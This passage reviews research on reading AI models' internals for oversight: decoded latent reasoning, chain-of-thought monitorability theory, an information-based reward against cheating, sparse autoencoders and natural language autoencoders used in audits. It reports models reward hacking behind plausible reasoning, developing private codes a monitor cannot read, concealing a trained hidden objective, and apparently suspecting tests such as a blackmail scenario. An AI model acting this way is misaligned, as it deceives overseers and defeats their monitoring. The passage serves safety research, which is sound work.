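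Counting numbers in the question as available, the search found a correct solution for 65 to 93 percent of the problems that the models answered correctly. In three of the four models, the vectors usually held the intermediate results but not the numbers that went into them, and the search succeeded in only 8 to 17 percent of cases when numbers in the question weren't counted. It also found a correct solution for 24 to 36 percent of wrongly answered problems. It found solutions borrowed from other problems in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, even though it tried five for each problem, so the method doesn't find just any solution it tests.

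An overseer usually doesn't have the correct solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method, which guesses the calculation behind each vector and tests the guess by changing the question. If a vector seems to encode 10 × 3 = 30, changing "3 crosswords" to "6 crosswords" should change the number closest to the vector from 30 to 60. They tried three changes for each step and called a solution verified if every step passed.

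For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this method produced a verified solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one test, and for 67 percent when each had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. The lack of a verified solution could therefore warn an overseer that an answer is probably wrong, but it also leaves the overseer without an explanation more often for wrong answers, where one is most needed. The rate of verified solutions was up to 49 points lower for the Llama version of Coconut than for the GPT-2 version.

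Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the recovered steps cause the models' answers. They also caution that the steps may be easy to find because both systems learned from written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during its initial training might not organise its vectors around words and numbers.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the decoded text reflects the model's reasoning by asking GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the text agreed with the model's final answer. Ratings averaged between 0.49 and 0.53 for correct answers and between 0.24 and 0.27 for wrong ones. The researchers take this gap as evidence that the text contains genuine reasoning.

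The gap would appear even if the text and the answer were unrelated. If the decoded reasoning reached the right conclusion half the time, whatever the model answered, it would agree with half of the correct answers and almost none of the wrong ones. Agreement on wrong answers would be better evidence, because two separate attempts rarely make the same mistake, but the scores on wrong answers were low. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with images, the method scored 0.21 overall and Heima 0.17. This suggests better agreement than with separate decoders, but not that the text explains the answer.

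In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a ship sails for three hours at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model must work out how long the return takes. The decoded reasoning contained the correct steps, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5, but the model answered 2. An overseer who read only the decoded text would have found no error. Zhao and colleagues accept that "self-explainable" means that the model can decode its vectors, not that its reasoning is fully transparent.

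*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a stricter test with pairs of problems that differ in an intermediate value. The decoded text usually contained the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in other latent systems. But the text contained every reference result in the right order for only about half of the questions. Changing the question can also affect the text and the answer separately, so showing that the answer depends on the vectors requires changing only the vectors, as in the removal tests.

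Some researchers don't claim that the decoded text is faithful to the model's hidden reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026), for example, uses decoded text only to check whether the vectors match the general approach of the program the model writes.

### What a monitor can learn from reasoning

Written reasoning can also fail to reveal what a model will do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive the conditions under which a monitor can learn from it. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output and S a fact about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning, minus that of the best monitor that sees only the prompt. With information in nats,

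0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(S;Z|X)).

If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats about S, it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The information that the reasoning gives about the whole output splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(S;Z|X) + I(O;Z|S,X).

If the left side is zero, so is the first term on the right, and the monitor gains nothing. Information about the output is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because all of it may be in the last term. For example, the reasoning might reveal a program's variable names but not whether the program cheats.

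These quantities don't apply directly to latent reasoning. A model picks the words of its written reasoning partly at random, so the text can reveal which of several approaches it took. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the question and the weights completely determine the vectors, so I(O;Z|X) is zero even if the answer depends on the vectors. Decoding them can still give an overseer usable information, because it may reveal results the overseer would otherwise have to compute. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this kind of computational advantage.

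Real monitors also fall short of the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues identify two sources of error. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning, compared with the model's true probabilities. It would be large if the model reasoned in a private code. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge S even if it knew the output, for instance because it can't recognise a cheating program. Both are average Kullback–Leibler divergences, and the loss of accuracy is at most

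√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, but it can still misjudge what it reads, which is called elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect this error to be the larger problem for current models, which are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. During reinforcement learning, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt x. For an attempt with reasoning z and output o, the estimated information is

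log p(o|z,x) − log[(1/16) Σₖ p(o|zₖ,x)],

where zₖ is the reasoning from attempt k. The estimate is high when the output is much more probable after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. The researchers divide it by the length of the output, scale and cap it, and add it to the task reward. No one has to label which outputs are cheating.

They tested this on three tasks that a model could cheat on. In coding, a program could pass two visible tests and fail a hidden one. In mathematics, the grader accepted any negative number. The third task was to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial one. A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

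In mathematics and Lean, training on the task reward alone led the model to write plausible reasoning and then give a cheating answer. Adding a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest made this deception worse, and it then appeared in coding too. When the information reward was also added, cheating disappeared in coding during training, never emerged in mathematics, and fell substantially in Lean but did not disappear.

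The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage (how fully it laid out the steps to the answer). Legibility was close to 4 under every reward, including those that produced deception, so readable text is not evidence of honest reasoning. Compared with training on the task and monitor rewards, the information reward raised coverage from 1.67 to 2.60 in coding and from 0.97 to 2.47 in Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 in mathematics.

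The information reward's effect on capability varied. With a 3B model and a coding reward that checked all three tests, adding the information reward could lower the pass rate, though careful tuning mostly prevented this. On science questions, GPT-OSS-120B was 81.6 percent accurate with the information reward and 91.4 percent without it. When the prompt described the reward and how to exploit it, accuracy was 90.0 percent with the information reward and 89.8 percent without it, so the size of any loss in capability is uncertain.

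A model might also earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When GPT-OSS-120B was told in its prompt that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55.1 percent of its reasoning texts contained the answer at least twice, up from 3.8 percent. GPT-5.4-mini classified only about 1 percent as deliberate attempts to exploit the grader, and the estimated information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064.

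A private code would be harder to detect. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can interpret can be rewarded as highly as plain English. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3B model for solving equations while convincing the monitor that it would fail. In one of five runs with the information reward, the model developed reasoning that the monitor could not read. That run had by far the highest estimated information, but the model could no longer solve the equations reliably. Anwar and colleagues suggest computing the reward with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, which would not reward a code that the other model can't read, but they did not test this.

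## Sparse autoencoders and the limits of a readable code

The decoding loss and the information reward both change the model the overseer wants to read. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to describe the activations of a model that is already trained. Its encoder scores each of the m features in its dictionary, where m is usually many times the number of values in the activation h. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as h, and adds the results to get the rebuilt activation ĥ.

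The features start without names. Researchers label each one afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained such autoencoders on Google's Gemma 3 models. The loss given earlier penalised the sum of the scores, but theirs penalises the number of active features, ‖c‖₀, for departing from a target L:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(2/L)(‖c‖₀ − L)².

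They also added a secondary penalty on features that are active very often. Training adjusts only the encoder and decoder. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few autoencoders so that Gemma's predictions would change less when ĥ replaced h, but this too changed only the autoencoders' weights. The model therefore stays as capable as before, but it also doesn't retain any facts it would otherwise lose.

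Features can help developers diagnose a fault. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Qwen models, describes a reply to an English prompt that drifted into Chinese. The developers found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it during generation removed the Chinese. This is a selected example, but it shows that the feature affected what the model wrote. The developers also used features in training to make such mixing rarer. Unlike suppression during generation, this changes the model's weights.

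### The length of a description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder and a message for each activation. With many activations, the decoder adds little to the total length. Each message must state which features are active and how strongly. If each strength takes B bits, the length for k active features out of m is at most about

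k × (B + log₂ m).

If two of eight features are active, and each takes 3 bits to identify and 7 bits to record its strength, the message is 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 bits long. The autoencoder can then be treated as a rate-distortion problem, where the rate is the length of the message and the distortion is the squared error of the reconstruction ĥ.

The table shows the formula's results, again with 7 bits per number, for a GPT-2 autoencoder that Ayonrinde and colleagues use as an example and for two autoencoders from *Qwen-Scope*.

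| Model | What the message contains | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All 768 values | 5,376 |
| GPT-2 | 65 of 25,000 features | 1,405 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | All 2,048 values | 14,336 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 of 32,768 features | 1,100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 of 131,072 features | 2,400 |

The shorter messages are also less accurate. The GPT-2 code, for instance, recovers 93 percent of the variance.

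Fewer active features don't always make a shorter message. Suppose a dictionary had one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would ever be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms that its formula adds.) An overseer would also learn only which text the model had read.

The same problem can arise on a smaller scale. Suppose two independent properties, A and B, are each present half the time. If an autoencoder learns one feature for each, one feature is active on average, and recording which are active takes two bits. It can instead learn three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both". This lowers the average to 0.75 active features, but recording them now takes 2.43 bits if each feature is coded separately. Penalising description length instead of the number of active features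 removes the incentive to split features this way.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The shortest descriptions used pen strokes that several digits share. Codes with more active features used small fragments, and codes with fewer active features used nearly whole digits. The researchers judged the strokes easiest to interpret, but they did not test whether people understood them better.

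### Features that stand for several things

A short and accurate code is still hard to read if one feature stands for several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add it as a third quantity alongside rate and distortion. They assume that each activation is a sum of fixed directions v₁, …, vₙ, one for every concept present. If the autoencoder's features have directions d₁, …, dₘ, their polysemanticity is

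P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − max over ℓ of cos²(dᵢ, v_ℓ)).

A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes nothing to the sum. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 1/2 with each, so it contributes 1/2. For the rate, Mencattini and colleagues use the average number of active features instead of bits. The lowest rate that meets limits on the other two quantities is

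R(D₀, P₀) = min rate, subject to distortion ≤ D₀ and polysemanticity ≤ P₀.

Tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never reduce this rate, because a stricter limit only removes candidate autoencoders. For the same reason, it can never reduce the distortion at a fixed rate. This holds for any data, but it doesn't show that purer features must increase either the rate or the distortion. The paper's statement that greater purity is "never a free lunch" therefore needs further assumptions.

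Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are either present or absent, that their directions are perpendicular, that the autoencoder adds no constant offset, and that each feature is a plain sum of concepts. If every feature stands for a single concept, then

distortion + rate = average number of concepts present.

Each concept present either takes up one active feature or adds one unit of squared error. A mixed feature can represent two concepts while taking up only one active feature. If the best code with at most k active features uses mixing, and no single-concept code within that limit is as accurate, then a single-concept code needs more than k active features on average to match its accuracy.

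Combining concepts in one feature can reduce reconstruction error. For example, in a set of photographs, cats appear with a sofa in 30 percent and without one in 10 percent, sofas never appear without a cat, and lamps appear in half. If the dictionary has room for only two features, the best single-concept choice is "cat" and "lamp". This misses every sofa, so the average error is 0.3. Replacing "cat" with "cat with a sofa" reduces the error to 0.1, because the code now misses only the cats without sofas. But a cat on the lawn activates neither feature, so an overseer reading the code would not know it was there.

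This swap reduces the error whenever cats appear with sofas more often than without them, even if the two are uncorrelated. For example, if all three things appeared independently, each in 80 percent of photographs, merging two of them would reduce the error.

In an experiment with 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, Mencattini and colleagues varied the number of active features from one to eight and penalized polysemanticity with different strengths. Restricting any one of the three quantities worsened the best combinations of the other two. The exact formula does not apply here, because 20 directions cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, but the tradeoff still appeared.

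Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers judge an autoencoder's features with indirect scores. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of these scores on autoencoders for Gemma. They compared pairs in which one autoencoder was at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion, and they expected that autoencoder's features to be more polysemantic. AutoInterp, which uses a language model as the judge, ranked 89 percent of pairs in the opposite order, compared with 50 percent for a random score. The best score, based on probes, got the order wrong in 35 percent of pairs. With a different type of autoencoder, eight of the nine scores did worse than chance.

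However, these results are weak evidence against AutoInterp. The theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity that any autoencoder could reach within the limits, not how two particular autoencoders compare. A well-trained autoencoder can do better than a badly trained one on all three quantities without contradicting the theorem.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this more directly on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. Three of the four designs tested explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the true features; one of them, BatchTopK, found three. The TopK design found 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common, but only 43 percent, mostly common ones, when their frequencies varied. An overseer looking for rare behaviour would need the features that these autoencoders are most likely to miss.

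### More features than dimensions

A model's activations are hard to interpret partly because a layer can represent more features than it has units. It does this by giving features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, but this does little harm if only a few are active at once.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure superposition with sparse autoencoders. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features F and the superposition ψ are

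F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ) and ψ = F/N.

Five equally used features give F = 5, so a layer of two units has ψ = 5/2 = 2.5. Features that contribute little to the total activation add less to F. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of units the layer would need to represent its features without interference, so a ψ above 1 means the layer compresses its features with some loss.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy models that passed 20 features through five units. Values computed from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed from the models' own weights. In real networks the result depends on the autoencoder, so the researchers recommend using the measure to compare networks, not to count features.

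They then used it to test whether adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network err, exploit interference between features. If they do, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. In small image classifiers, this training raised the effective number of features by up to 100 percent with two classes but lowered it by up to 60 percent with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features while the number in deep layers increased up to fourfold, but the increase disappeared when the researchers cut the network's width to a quarter.

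Superposition therefore can't be the whole explanation for adversarial vulnerability, and the experiments don't establish whether it is a cause. An overseer also can't count on robustness training to reduce the number of features to read. The pattern fits the earlier argument about capacity, since networks with spare capacity gained features and those without it lost some.

### Running a model on rebuilt activations

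An overseer who reads the code sees only what is in ĥ, while the model computes with h. To measure how much the difference matters, researchers replace h with ĥ, run the remaining layers and see how much worse the model predicts text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) tests this at the middle layer of nine models, using TopK autoencoders with 64 active features. The loss rose by 0.08 to 0.24 nats per token. The table shows four of the models, including those with the smallest and largest increases.

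| Model | Loss with real activations (nats) | Increase with rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 |

For Llama, the increase means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 8.5 percent. The increase measures how much the model relies on what the overseer's code omits or distorts. It doesn't affect users, because the deployed model still runs on h.

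The size of the increase depends heavily on the autoencoder and how researchers run it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the activations at layer 16 with reconstructions raised the loss from 5.3 to 10.7 bits per token, compared with an increase of only 0.13 bits in Delisle and Tan's test at the same depth. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used different autoencoders and text, and kept only the 64 largest features, regardless of how each autoencoder was originally set to select them. Because the models are so similar, most of the gap probably comes from these choices.

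The increase in loss also depends on which layer is replaced. In the same study, replacing layer 4 raised the loss to 15.7 bits, close to the 17 bits of random guessing. Replacing layer 30 raised it to only 6.2 bits, and the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same 67 percent of the time. Part of the damage at early layers came from later layers amplifying the errors, so a large increase in loss doesn't mean that the code is missing a similarly large amount of information.

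The fraction of variance explained can hide these errors. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside a single dominant direction. A few extremely large values, called massive activations, put all but about 0.11 percent of the variance along that direction, which the autoencoders rebuilt almost perfectly. Missing a third of the rest therefore lowered the total explained by only 0.04 percentage points. Across the models tested, the autoencoders missed 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

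Massive activations also made the list of important features unreliable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one raised the loss, then trained new autoencoders from different random starting points. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Two overseers with equally accurate autoencoders could therefore get almost entirely different lists.

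The researchers fixed much of this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the rebuilt activation. In the affected models, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. For Qwen, the increase in loss fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, so a better autoencoder can recover some of what the code missed.

A small increase in average loss can hide an important omission. Suppose the code drops a fact that the overseer might need, but that matters for only one token in 10,000. If dropping it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats.

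Developers could remove the mismatch by running the deployed model on ĥ, so that every later layer used only the information in the code. The increase in loss would then be a real reduction in the deployed model's capability. But the features could still carry more information than their labels suggest, as the scores in concept bottleneck models do.

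## Testing a written explanation by rebuilding the activation

Someone has to label the features of a sparse autoencoder after training, and the labels can be wrong. A natural language autoencoder encodes activations as prose, which an overseer can read directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, after using it to audit Anthropic's models before release. Auditors have made discoveries with these explanations, but a high reconstruction score is poor evidence that a particular explanation is true.

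### How the two models learn

Training repeats four steps:

1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, reads a text. The researchers take its activation h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted where the vector for one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs, z.
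3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer h came from, reads z. A learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate, ĥ(z).
4. The error of the estimate updates both models.

The loss is the average squared error, E‖h − ĥ(z)‖², which the fraction of variance explained (FVE) converts into a score. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, and the error cannot pass back through them in the usual way. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest error more likely.

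Training fails if it starts from plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the information a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of training time adds roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

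The loss does not require the explanations to be in English. In some early runs without the warm start, they degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for departing too far from the verbalizer's original word choices keep the text readable, so readability is not evidence that the reconstruction objective is working as hoped.

### What auditors learned from the text

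An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript it replied in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from replying in Russian. Four other transcripts, each with a different language, showed the same early references. The researchers suspected that faulty training examples had taught the model to guess users' native languages. They then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

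The explanations also helped reveal when a model suspected a test. Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did not do so, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an explanation of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

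To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each response. A grader model flagged a response if any of the 50 explanations showed signs of awareness of being tested. It flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model being evaluated never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1 percent for real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

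The researchers could not check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, so they tried to change them. The rate rose when they steered the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they steered away. Rewriting prompts to sound more like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried.

These checks support comparisons between conditions, but the rates themselves mean little. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, independently each time, about 5 percent of responses would count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens taken from a response of several thousand usually missed the relevant passage.

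The auditing benchmark had a known answer because researchers had trained its target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to pursue the hidden objective described earlier of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, then trained it to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited such biases. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the target's training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

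This is a clear improvement, although the better agents still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. The explanations added nothing when agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, where searching worked well by itself. The explanations also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. The choice of layer mattered too, because explanations of a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

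### Most checkable claims lack support

An explanation can be useful to an auditor even when most of its details are wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues measured usefulness and accuracy separately. For usefulness, a judge model was given only the explanation and answered questions about the source text or what came next. For accuracy, the judge was also given the source text, split the explanation into individual claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the text.

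One source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but the three names it gave were all wrong. Two of them, "Gellell" and "Ellzell", resemble the real surname, so even a false claim may contain information a reconstructor can use.

Lek and colleagues examined the four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the systems' explanations were unsupported or contradicted. Yet the judge could use the same explanations to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time.

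A claim that the text does not support may still be true of the model. For example, a model reading about a dynasty could well represent a king the text has not yet named. That possibility does not excuse an explanation that misquotes the text, and the headline figures, which come from an automated judge, do not separate the two cases. Even so, an overseer cannot safely take an individual detail in these explanations as a fact about the input.

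When Lek and colleagues retrained the system on three open models, the explanations got worse as reconstruction improved. The team measured this with an index that combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects, both relative to their values after the warm start. The index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

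The index used in these correlations doesn't measure confabulation alone, and most of its rise probably came from worse writing. The number of writing defects per explanation roughly doubled or more, while the share of bad claims, already high, rose by at most 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in Anthropic's models. The two studies disagree about whether confabulation gets worse, but better reconstruction did not make it rarer in either.

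That is surprising, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The difference was noisy in individual cases and evidently too weak for training to eliminate false claims. Broad claims about a text's theme were more often true than specific ones, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more often true. The researchers therefore recommend reading for repeated themes and checking anything important by another method.

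### Information that squared error cannot reward

Squared error can also give no credit for a true and informative statement. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation of two numbers that points right, left, up or down, each with equal probability:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1).

Suppose an explanation correctly states that the direction is horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities, so it supplies one bit of information. The reconstructor has to answer with a single vector u of length 1, and its average error is

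E‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 u·μ,

where μ is the average of the activations that the explanation leaves possible. Without the explanation, the four directions cancel and μ is (0, 0). With it, left and right cancel and μ is still (0, 0). The error is 2 in both cases, whatever u is, so the verbalizer earns nothing for its bit of information. Letting the reconstructor answer with a vector of any length would not help, because its best answer would then be (0, 0) in both cases, with an error of 1.

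Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1,

where ε is Gaussian noise. The reconstructor has to remove the noise with the help of the explanation. Suppose that the true direction is right, that a and b are equal, and that the noisy copy happens to be (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to right and up. Without the explanation, the best estimate is a compromise, (0.30, 0.30), with a squared error of 0.58. Knowing that the direction is horizontal rules out up, so the best estimate becomes (0.61, 0) and the error falls to 0.15.

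The verbalizer's reward adds up the improvement over many noise levels. Intermediate levels matter most, because an almost clean copy reveals the activation regardless of the explanation, and an almost completely noisy one leaves only the average to work from. With Lek and colleagues' weighting, the word "horizontal" adds about ln 2 (0.69) nats to the reward, which matches the one bit of information it carries.

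They compared the two training methods on three models. In the table, "classification" is the judge's accuracy on 12 kinds of question about the source text.

| Target model | Training | Classification (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 79.7 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
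| Gemma-3-12B | Squared error | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 77.5 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of bad claims by 8.5 to 17 points with almost no change in classification. In two of the three target models, explanations became slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and in the third they became slightly more useful. But even in the best case, three claims in five lacked support.

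The four-direction example does not fully explain this improvement. In that example, squared error fails to reward true information. Confabulation is a different problem, because it involves false information that squared error fails to penalize. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their new reward also does not require claims to match the source text, and that other differences between the training runs may explain some of the results.

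### Changing one claim at a time

In July 2026, Dingeto tested directly whether the reconstruction punishes false claims, using Anthropic's released system for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit scored each reconstruction by

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors and the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from unrelated texts. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. The original explanations scored 0.84. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, left everything else alone, and rebuilt the activation. A claim counted as grounded if the change lowered the score by more than a set threshold.

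Of 1,517 claims, 4.2 percent were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1 percent at 0.05 and 1.6 percent at 0.10. For nearly all the others, an overseer could have read a false version of the claim and seen almost the same score. These percentages are lower bounds, because the reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the audit recovered it only 28 percent of the time.

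Paraphrasing an explanation barely affected its score, but masking the content words lowered it sharply. The reconstruction therefore depends much more on the general subject of the text than on its details. Consistent with this, probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as the general subject.

Dingeto's conclusion that most of the specific facts are missing from the activation can't be literally true of facts that the prompt determines, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never share an activation. More likely, the details are there in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and they account for too little of the variance to affect the score much. Training a verbalizer on squared error would then do little to make it get them right, just as the encoder in the earlier Gaussian example used its first two bits on brightness.

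Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the reward without raising the number of grounded claims in the independent audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

### Private codes

In the released system, the reconstruction mostly ignored false details, but Dingeto found a synthetic setting in which the reconstruction relied on them. Small models read stories and marketplace scenes generated from a template, so the true value of every detail was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the wording was false but changing it damaged the reconstruction. For example, if a pair used "silver" to mean a lamp, an overseer would read a false statement about silver, while the reconstructor would correctly recover the lamp.

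One code used a detail that appeared in the template only after the point where Dingeto took the activation. The activation could not have contained this detail, so the verbalizer was using that part of the sentence to encode other information.

Replacing the reconstructor exposes such codes. When Dingeto used one that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of grounded claims in the coded parts of the template fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims remained grounded, so a worse reconstructor alone does not explain the drop. As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the target model to make chosen content easier to read.

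In a 2017 precedent, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler studied CycleGAN, a system that translates pictures from one type to another and back. Its training required the second translation to recover the original picture. The networks did this by hiding data about the original in the intermediate picture, where a person would not notice it.

The evidence for private codes in full-sized language models is much weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs of their explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstruction does not rely heavily on exact wording. It could still rely on a code based on meaning, because a code in which "silver" stands for the lamp would survive translation into French.

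*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested explanations from two of the released systems on outside reconstructors. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did at least as well as the verbalizer's paired reconstructor. For Gemma-3-12B, the paired reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that the pair shared some private conventions. No reconstruction score can rule out such conventions, just as accurately redrawn handwritten digits cannot show whether a model has swapped their names.

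### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even an explanation in plain English may score well because of the part that matters least to an overseer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of an explanation with two claims, that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

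A description can identify an activation correctly but be wrong about what the activation does. Overseers usually want to know what it does, and to find out, they have to change the activation and observe how the model responds.

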